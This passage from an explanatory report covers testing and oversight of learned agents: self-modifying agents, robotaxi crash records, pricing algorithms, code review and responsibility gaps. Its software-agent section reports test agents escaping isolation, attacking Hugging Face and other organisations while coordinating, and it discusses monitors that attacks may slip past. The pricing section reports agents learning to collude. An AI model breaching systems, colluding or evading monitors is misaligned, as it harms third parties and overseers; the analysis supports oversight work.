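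Liao and colleagues try to learn more from each robot trial. They vary the object's position on a grid of 121 squares, the height of the table and the position of the camera. After some random trials, a statistical model estimates how well the robot would do in every combination of these conditions, and how uncertain each estimate is. The system picks the next trial based on how much information it should add, a person runs it on the real robot, and the model updates its estimates. In 2,331 real trials over three tasks, this method typically needed 20 to 40% fewer trials than choosing them at random.

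Factor-based testing mainly addresses conditions outside the usual test, by mapping where the robot is likely to fail. It also reduces the number of trials needed for that map. It doesn't replace the 3,000 runs, because the formula for rare failures assumes that trials are a random sample of the situations the robot will meet, and this method chooses them deliberately. People also have to name the factors, so the map will leave out wet objects if nobody lists them.

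### When the agent changes after the test

These calculations apply to only one version of an agent. Wang, Rao and colleagues observe this limit strictly, reporting each score for a fixed trained copy with fixed settings. If every edit voids the result, each one requires another 3,000 runs. An agent that edits itself ten times a day would need 30,000 runs a day. At one minute per run, that would occupy 21 computers around the clock. A single robot would need 50 hours of continuous trials for each edit. Liao and colleagues' entire study would be too small to test one version.

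A tester can avoid some of this work by showing that an edit leaves earlier runs unchanged. Suppose the tester has recorded 3,000 successful runs, including everything the agent observed and the random numbers it used. After an edit, the tester gives the new version the same observations and random numbers. If it chooses the same action at every step of a run, that run would have gone exactly as before, so the tester doesn't need to repeat it. If the new version chooses a different action in 60 of the runs, the tester repeats only those 60 from the same starting conditions. If they all succeed, the new version has in effect passed all 3,000.

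This works only if the agent had no access to the recorded runs when it chose the edit, because otherwise it could have adapted to them. The edit also has to be narrow. Advice that appears only in rare situations, as in TransHarness, might alter a few runs, while a new main prompt could alter nearly all of them. Adding a tool can have wider effects than its author expects, as the falling scores in EvoHarnessBench showed. Retraining a robot slightly changes almost every movement, so someone has to decide how much change is harmless. FailBank's limit on the average change is a weak basis for that decision, because a small average can hide a large change in a rare situation.

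Test results can also remain valid after an agent changes itself if they concern a part that the agent can't alter. For example, a separate program might have to approve every payment an agent makes. A tester can check that program thoroughly once, and the result holds however often the agent rewrites its own prompts, provided the agent still has no other way to send money. But the result covers only unauthorised payments, so the agent could still get worse at its job or cause other harm.

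A third possibility is to test the editing procedure instead of each edit. If a tester examines 300 randomly chosen edits that passed the agent's gate and finds no harmful ones, probably fewer than 1 per cent of such edits are harmful. At ten edits a day, that still allows about one harmful edit every ten days. The estimate assumes that later edits resemble earlier ones, which is doubtful for a design like Hyperagents, where the agent may rewrite the procedure that produces its edits. The operator would have to freeze that procedure or take a new sample each time it changed.

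## Records of learned agents in use

Agents in use encounter situations that nobody thought to set up in laboratory tests, and some of their failures become public. The most detailed records are for cars, because the American regulator requires companies to report certain crashes. The evidence on pricing programs comes from simulations and market data, and most of what is known about software agents comes from their makers.

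### Cars

Tesla and Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, both rely on learned networks. In 2024 Tesla's release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving described a single network, trained on millions of video clips, that had replaced more than 300,000 lines of handwritten code for city streets. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes learned networks that perceive the scene, predict what other road users will do and propose a path, and a separate layer that checks the path. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can't inspect either system.

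The two products also differ in who is responsible for the driving. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. FSD (Supervised), which Tesla sells to car owners, needs a driver who watches the road and takes over when necessary.

#### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around five American cities. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

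| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's researchers calculated human drivers' crash rates from police records and estimates of the miles that passenger vehicles drive in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. They also counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The second rate is the right one to compare with Waymo's, because the company reports every crash of its own cars.

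Police never hear about many minor injuries, so the researchers assume that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported and raise the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and there would still be a reduction of about 74 per cent.

The choice of city makes more difference, mostly because human crash rates vary between cities. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in Phoenix (0.56) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is therefore 71 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix and 90 per cent below it in San Francisco.

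The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. It is therefore suitable for estimating the effect of replacing average driving with Waymo, but it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive person in a new car. It doesn't account for the time of day either, although crash rates are higher late at night.

Waymo's own staff did this analysis. They published the underlying data, and their method comes from peer-reviewed work, including Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). An outside analysis by the IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The institute looked at 736 crashes of self-driving vehicles and judged that only 22 per cent were serious enough for a police report. Waymo's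 cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. The institute couldn't calculate rates for other companies because it had no mileage data for them.

The evidence on the worst crashes is weaker. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Even if the benchmark is exactly right, the true reduction could be between about 85 and 99 per cent. The count may also be slightly low, because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

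These miles also cover many versions of the software, and Waymo approves each one separately before release. So they are better evidence of how Waymo's cars have driven over several years than of how the current version drives.

#### The school buses

A self-driving car can have a very good crash record and still repeat a particular mistake. In autumn 2025, schools in Austin and Atlanta reported that Waymo's cars were driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, which is illegal in every American state. Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November. By 1 December, Austin's school district had counted 20 violations, at least one after the update, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo then issued a formal recall.

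In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, began investigating whether the repair had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations came after the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Few of these violations would affect the injury rates, because passing a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash.

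One violation shows how hard it can be to identify which part of a system failed. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from the preliminary findings of federal accident investigators, who also found that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

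A human made the immediate mistake, but the car's perception system may have assigned low confidence to signals it should have recognised. Waymo's engineers had also decided when the car should request help and how much weight it should give the answer. To separate these causes, an investigator would need the car's internal records and would have to rerun the scene with a correct answer or with no answer.

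A repair may also leave the learned part unchanged. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio at about 40 miles an hour. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that the company recalled up to 3,791 vehicles, tightened its weather limits, updated its maps and installed interim updates. Weather limits and maps keep cars away from water even if the network is no better at recognising it. Waymo later suspended service in six cities after videos showed two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta.

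NHTSA is separately investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. In July it also warned developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers, as Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports.

The regulator has open inquiries into Tesla's driverless taxis too. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opens an audit of how Tesla certified a car that has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that the taxis speed near schools. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. An open inquiry isn't a finding of fault, and a company with more cars on the road tends to attract more inquiries.

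#### Tesla's figures

Tesla's record covers far more miles but is harder to interpret. The company counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD engaged in North America, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Electrek reports that Tesla compares this with one every 660,000 miles for the average American driver, which would mean that FSD has an eighth as many per mile.

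Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* examined an earlier version of these claims and concluded that none of them held up. One of his concerns is that the average American car is more than 12 years old, so part of the difference may come from newer brakes, sensors and airbags rather than from FSD. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, and they may choose easier roads.

The figures also measure the software and the driver together. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver pulls the car back, no collision is counted. The figures therefore can't show how often the car would crash without a driver. It is still reasonable to include the driver's help in a safety figure for the product Tesla sells, because that help is part of the product.

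Tesla has since published European data. Alvarez (2026), in *Europe*, reports the company's claim that FSD had 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving over 65 million kilometres in five countries. EVwire describes a later dashboard that draws on about 70,000 European users. Tesla collected the data and made the comparison in both cases.

Tesla's driverless-taxi service in Austin has a much smaller record, and a worse one. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, an outside estimate of the mileage, or one crash every 57,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's own figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for the average driver, though the two rates may include different kinds of minor contact. With so few crashes, the service's true average could plausibly be from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000.

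Even the number of crashes the software caused was uncertain. Tesla had asked NHTSA to keep parts of its crash reports confidential. When the full reports came out in May 2026, they suggested that a remote human operator had been driving in at least two crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence.

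#### Why the two records don't compare

Either company can look safer, depending on which crashes are counted. Tesla's figure of 5.3 million miles per major collision is about 0.19 collisions per million miles. Waymo's rate is higher, at 0.29, for crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, but much lower, at 0.05, for those that set off an airbag in the Waymo car itself. Even if the definitions matched, the comparison would still be affected by Tesla's human supervisors and the different mix of roads.

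The federal crash reports don't solve the problem. The maker of a driverless system must report even some crashes that only damage property. The maker of a driver-assistance system such as FSD (Supervised) has to report only crashes that involve a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that a company whose cars transmit a lot of data may report more crashes because it hears about more of them. Owners of other cars may never tell the manufacturer that driver assistance was on.

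The companies don't have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 reported Tesla driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal. Without the mileage for that month, nobody can tell whether the risk rose or people used the system more.

In NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, the regulator declined to require mileage or independent verification. It explained that it uses the reports as an early warning of defects, not as a way to rank companies, and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation. This is a sensible design for finding faults quickly, but it leaves buyers and researchers dependent on the mileage that companies choose to publish. (A draft bill in Congress would require regular mileage reports, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer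 for heavy trucking* (2026).)

### Prices

Programs that learn to set prices in competition with each other are a commercial example of multi-agent learning. Economists want to know whether such programs can learn to keep prices high without anyone instructing them to.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in a simulated market. Two firms sold similar products and chose among 15 prices in every round. Each firm used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how valuable each price seems in each situation. The situation *s* was the pair of prices from the previous round. After charging price *p*, the program updated its table:

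Q(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − α) Q(*s*, *p*) + α [profit + δ max Q(*s*′, *p*′)]

Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, δ is the weight on future profit (0.95 in the main experiment), and the last term is the value of the best price in the new situation *s*′. The programs chose many prices at random at first and fewer over time. They couldn't communicate, and their instructions contained nothing about cooperation.

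The researchers measured the outcome by the share of the possible extra profit that the firms captured:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means full competition, and a Δ of 1 means the firms earn as much as a monopolist would. If competitive profit is 100 and monopoly profit is 150, firms that earn 142.5 have a Δ of 0.85. The main experiment produced roughly that value, and most settings gave between 0.7 and 0.9. Δ fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

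The high prices could have meant only that the programs had failed to learn to compete, so the researchers tested this by forcing one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the old level. The first firm made less profit overall than if it had left its price alone. Economists expect cartels to punish members this way for undercutting the rest, and the programs had learned to do it by trial and error.

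The most practical objection is that learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and no shop could afford to charge random prices for that long. The result also depends on the learning rule. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that prices came much closer to the competitive level when the programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged, by working out what those prices would have earned. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by Mistake*, argue that high prices can come from programs that stop exploring too early.

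Later work with language models weakens the objection about speed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents built on GPT-4 set prices against each other. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, without needing a long period of random pricing first. Apparently harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The market was still simulated.

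#### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in a real market. German petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities, and pricing software whose vendors said it learned from experience became widely available there around 2017. The researchers had the prices but no list of stations using the software.

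The researchers used changes in pricing behaviour to infer which stations had adopted pricing software. A station that adopts such software should start to change its prices more often, in smaller steps, and respond faster to its rivals. The researchers looked for sudden, lasting changes in these measures and classed a station as an adopter if at least two changed at about the same time. Adopters might differ from other stations in ways that affect profit, such as having better management. The researchers therefore used adoption by other stations of the same brand to predict whether a station would adopt, assuming that the head office's decision depended little on conditions at any one station.

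In the 2020 version of the study, adoption raised the average station's margin, the difference between its selling price and its wholesale cost, by about 9 per cent. Margins did not rise at stations with no competitor nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted but rose by 28 per cent when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which suggests that the programs needed time to learn.

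This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped stations predict demand, because stations without competitors should then have gained too. But the researchers never saw the software, so some stations they counted as users may have changed their pricing for another reason, and some users may have gone undetected. Random errors of this kind would tend to make the measured effect too small, but errors related to a chain's other business decisions could make it too small or too large.

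Even a correct list of adopters wouldn't show that learning caused the price increase. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that fairly simple rules can raise prices if one firm can respond faster than another. A handwritten rule such as "match any price cut within minutes" gives rivals little reason to cut their prices. To tell whether learning or fast responses raised prices, an investigator would need the program and its training records, or an experiment that switched off the learning and kept the speed of response.

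### Software agents

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test or in training had accessed external computer systems without permission. The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, and the agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment.

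| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published reports | 46 |

The victim made the attack public four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them.

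The 700 agents were in contact, so one agent's discovery could affect what hundreds of others did, and they shouldn't be counted as 700 separate failures. The number of comparable tests OpenAI had run, including those in which the agents stayed where they were supposed to, would be more useful for estimating how often such attacks occur. A list of incidents doesn't include that number, and a company that runs more tests or searches its logs more carefully will tend to report more incidents.

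The delay was longer in other cases. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, and that the tests went back to April. The earliest of these events therefore went about three months or more without public notice. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer. An event, its discovery and its disclosure can be months apart, so a month with few events in the public record may only mean that nobody has looked for them yet.

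Anthropic described its tests as misconfigured, which makes it harder to tell what caused the breach. The right settings would have given the agents no route to the outside organisations, but a more cautious agent might have stopped even under the wrong settings when it noticed that its target was real. An investigator could test both explanations by running the same model in a corrected copy of the environment and a different model in the faulty one, with simulated targets in place of the real organisations. If only correcting the settings prevents the breach, the configuration is the better place to start repairs. If either change prevents it, the developer has two safeguards to strengthen, and fixing only the settings would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

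## Who checks agents in practice

Tracing a breach to a model or to its settings requires access to both, which usually only the developer has. Everyone else depends on what the developer publishes about its tests, which is often very little. Once an agent is in use, other people may check its work. The best evidence about these reviewers comes from programming, because programmers' tools record who reviewed each change.

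### What developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the public could find out about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. The researchers used language models with search tools to find 95 candidates, then decided themselves which to include. An agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer and handle loosely worded tasks. It also had to be prominent, for example because its developer was worth at least a billion dollars. Finally, the public had to be able to use it for general work without programming skills. The final list has 12 chat assistants, five agents that operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. It includes no robots and no agents for a single field, such as legal analysis.

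The researchers used public sources to fill in 45 fields for each of 30 agents. A second person checked every entry, but nobody tested the agents. Eight of the fields concerned safety and evaluation, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in those fields. These gaps were most common for business platforms (66 per cent) and least common for chat assistants (44 per cent).

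Developers had published no results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues could document outside testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming agent Codex. Four agents, ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, had their own safety reports. One of the index's case studies counts only two, so the number may depend on what qualifies as a separate report. Most other chat assistants relied on reports about the underlying model, which can't cover tools, memory and permissions that another company adds later.

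A developer that publishes nothing may still test carefully. HubSpot, which sells Breeze, a platform for building business agents, reports that an outside firm tested its security, but gives no method or results. Staufer and colleagues therefore write "none found" when public information is missing and reserve "none" for a confirmed absence. They also gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. About 23 per cent replied, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A company with unpublished tests could easily have mentioned them, but its failure to reply is only weak evidence that it had none.

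### Reviewing what agents write

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the pull requests of 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written.

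Among the 564 developers with enough data, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This increase also reflects other changes at the company. After comparing developers with coworkers in the same months, He and colleagues estimate that AI use alone multiplied output by about 1.46. They are more sure of the direction than the exact figure, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

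Over the same period, total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs. The company made up most of the difference with automated review.

| Type of review | Share of pull requests at first | Share by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
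| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

If the first column describes early 2025, there were about 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so the total amount of detailed human review also grew. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

The study found no sudden drop in quality. The share of reverts, changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly. The researchers call the merge rate essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91 to 85 per cent, so the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9 to 15 per cent.

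Neither the merge rate nor the revert rate is a good measure of how well people review. Reviewers help decide what merges, so approving everything would raise the merge rate. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. He and colleagues found that as developers' AI use grew, they submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell how many fixes were for old faults and how many were for faults in new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. This is a rough check, because the researchers didn't know which files each change affected.

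There is some evidence that reviewers took AI-written changes seriously. After June 2025, these changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review.

The company had many new projects and no spending limit for AI tools, so its experience may not be typical. Records from public software projects also show little human review of AI-written work, but the rates vary widely. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Agents wrote 72 per cent of the review comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Among these, contributions from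 people who had written little of the existing code were merged faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Both studies could count only recorded reviews, and a maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that review depends partly on who submits the work. In projects from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, a second person formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traceable use, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. "Fleet operators", a name that suggests people who run many agents at once, had the lowest rate, at below 30 per cent, though it was 40 per cent in a fixed set of active projects. But colleagues had reviewed only about half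 of this group's work in early 2024, before programming agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

### Watching agents at work

A pull request waits for review, but an agent that books a flight or steers a car may have finished before its supervisor notices a mistake. He et al. cite older research on automation warning that people tend to rely too much on a system they supervise when they can't keep up with it.

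Customers also need a way to intervene. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them, and four operate autonomously without one. Some programming agents ask for permission before they edit a file or run a command, while some browser agents ask only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Users of two of the five browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, can't easily step in until the task is over. Twelve of the 30 agents either give customers no way to monitor their usage or only notify them when they reach a usage limit.

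A stop button helps only if someone is paying attention. A driver using Tesla's FSD (Supervised) may go for hours without needing to correct it and then have a second or two to react. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 58 metres in two seconds. To find out how well drivers supervise the system, researchers would need to measure whether drivers notice a problem, how quickly they take over and whether they then do the right thing. They would also need to repeat the test after weeks of uneventful driving, when attention may have faded. The index and the pull-request studies cover only software, so they provide no evidence on these questions for cars or robots, or on how robot makers test their products before release.

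### Thirty thousand agents and fifty transcripts

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, software does most of the monitoring of agents. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports the company's figures from September 2026. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

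Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If Claude tends to overrate or underrate its share of the work, the 26 per cent figure will be too high or too low. Having people rate a random sample of the same tasks would reveal this bias. The definition also assumes human supervision without measuring how close it is.

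A monitor checks every action by these agents before it happens. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

Reviewing fifty cases a week may be enough if the software reliably picks out the most serious ones. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of those attacks get through the later filters to a human reviewer. If, hypothetically, a monitor flagged 95 per cent of attacks and the later filters kept 60 per cent of those, people would see only 57 per cent of the attacks.

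People still review some of Anthropic's work more directly. In August 2026 the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that some high-risk training environments would stay paused until staff could review them manually. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company. If writing and reviewing a change each take an hour, making the writing ten times faster cuts the total from 120 minutes to 66. Any further large gain has to come from spending less time on review, so the company has a strong incentive to automate review or do less of it.

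Outside evaluators see only part of this work. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research. It objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. METR also drew on its own research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers from surveys like Anthropic's. The report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so METR's review didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees'.

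### How the work is divided

Across these sources, each party checks something different. In the table, an integrator is a company that builds an agent product on another company's model.

| Party | What it usually checks | What others may wrongly assume it has checked |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model and sometimes its own agents | Agents that other companies build on the model |
| Integrator | Data security and the platform | Each customer's instructions and permissions |
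| Customer | Some actions and results | The finished agent under realistic conditions |
| Outside evaluator | The versions and evidence it receives | Later versions and internal records it never saw |
| Automated reviewer | Code changes or an agent's actions | Faults that only a person would recognise |

HubSpot's Breeze shows how a check can be missed when responsibility is split among these parties. OpenAI provides the model, HubSpot provides the platform, and a customer writes the instructions and decides what triggers the agent. Suppose a customer has an agent update its sales records whenever an email arrives. OpenAI doesn't know about this setup, HubSpot can't foresee every customer's use, and the customer can't inspect the model. The customer can best test the whole setup with realistic emails, including ones that try to trick the agent, but HubSpot's security certificates may give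 the impression that somebody has already done this.

A second review of the same change can also add little. If an automated reviewer and a person each miss 20 per cent of faults independently, only 4 per cent get past both. But 20 per cent get through if the person approves whatever the software has passed, even though the record shows two reviews. Nearly all the agents in the index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an automated reviewer may use the same model as the agent that wrote the code and miss the same faults.

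Human reviewers approved half of the pull requests in He and colleagues' study without leaving a comment, and the record can't show how carefully they read the code. A company could test this by planting known faults in a sample of changes and comparing how many its reviewers catch with and without seeing the automated verdict first.

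## Who is answerable for an agent's behaviour in theory and in law

However well a company tests its reviewers, some faults will get past them. When one hurts somebody, people want to know who is to blame and who has to pay. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether it is fair to blame anybody for what a learning machine does. Lawmakers have mostly avoided that question by giving companies duties to test, monitor and compensate, but few of those duties fit an agent that rewrites itself.

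### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely have chosen to act differently. With most machines, the operating manual determines who had this control. It describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If a burning candle sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible because candles aren't supposed to explode.

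Sometimes nobody is responsible. A technician who steers a Mars rover from Earth, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, may lose it in a hole during a sandstorm. People treat this as an accident and share the cost. Matthias argues that learning machines will make such cases common. He imagines a rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult it was to cross and uses these records to choose its route. If this rover drives into a hole, the technician has not given a wrong command, and the programmer may not have made a mistake either, because the rover chose its route using what it had learned on Mars.

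His argument has four premises:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a machine's action only if that person had enough knowledge of it and control over it.
2. The makers of a learning machine can't predict or control what it will do, because it changes its own rules while in use.
3. Its operators can't do so either, because it works too fast for them or has information that they lack.
4. Nobody else has the necessary control.

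If all four are true, there is some harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, and this is the responsibility gap. Matthias expects the gap to widen because he thinks simpler machines can't do the work society now wants done.

A maker's responsibility depends largely on how precisely it has to foresee the harm. In another of Matthias's examples, an office lift learns the building's traffic by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted that wait. It might be able to prove that average waiting times will fall as the lift learns, but Matthias replies that such a statistic doesn't rule out a particular error.

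However, people are often to blame for harm they couldn't predict in detail. A drunk driver doesn't know which pedestrian he will hit, but he knows what kind of risk he is taking. Similarly, the manufacturer knows that a lift learning by trial and error will sometimes keep people waiting. Its engineers could add a fixed rule that overrides the learned program and sends a lift to anybody who has waited five minutes. A manufacturer that leaves out such a rule has been careless about a risk it understood. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning.

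This reply narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because some harm will still occur when everyone has taken reasonable care, as with the rover in the sandstorm. The remaining questions are how common such harm will become and who should bear the loss.

### Frozen and self-modifying agents

The premise that makers lack control is weakest for a frozen agent. Although the maker can't foresee each failure and may be unable to read the network's weights, it can test the exact version that customers will get, estimate how often it will fail and decide whether to release it. Matthias recognises that people can test a trained network from the outside but can't fully check a system that keeps learning in use, because it is always changing.

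His premise is much more plausible for a self-modifying agent, because the maker may have tested a version that customers no longer use. Many people can also contribute to a change. If a customer-service agent learns from customers' ratings to skip identity checks, no customer has done anything wrong by giving a high rating, and the maker may never have seen the ratings.

But the maker chose what the agent could change. The maker could have put the identity check in a separate program, required every edit to pass a gate, or saved earlier versions. It therefore controls the limits of the agent's changes, even if it can't foresee the changes themselves. An agent that can rewrite its own gate is especially hard to predict, but that is a weak excuse for a maker that let the agent rewrite it.

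It is also easier to do without self-modification than without learning. Matthias argues that fixed programs can't manage a group of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower, or diagnose cancer where no specialist is available. But a company can often release tested updates instead of letting its agent modify itself. The agent then adapts more slowly, which would matter in some jobs. In other jobs, a company that lets its agent modify itself has chosen convenience and should answer for the extra risk.

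### One gap, several or none

Matthias writes as if there were only one kind of responsibility. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds and describes how AI can interfere with each.

| Kind of responsibility | What people expect | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Blame for wrongdoing that a person intended, knew about or could control | No individual could have predicted or prevented a crash |
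| Moral accountability | People can explain their actions to one another | A doctor can't explain a diagnosis that came from an opaque system |
| Public accountability | Public bodies explain their decisions to citizens | A government relies on a private system that is hard to scrutinise |
| Active responsibility | People work to prevent harm and promote shared goals | Engineers think only about the technical benefits |

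Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that gaps in culpability existed before learning machines. Large organisations have long caused harm to which many people each contributed a little, which is known as the problem of many hands. AI increases the number of contributors. One automated car may involve a driver, a carmaker, two software companies, a standards agency, a traffic authority, a licensing agency and thousands of other drivers whose trips supplied the data. Each may have a legitimate excuse for a crash that somebody could have avoided. If this happens often, they warn, people have less reason to be careful and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

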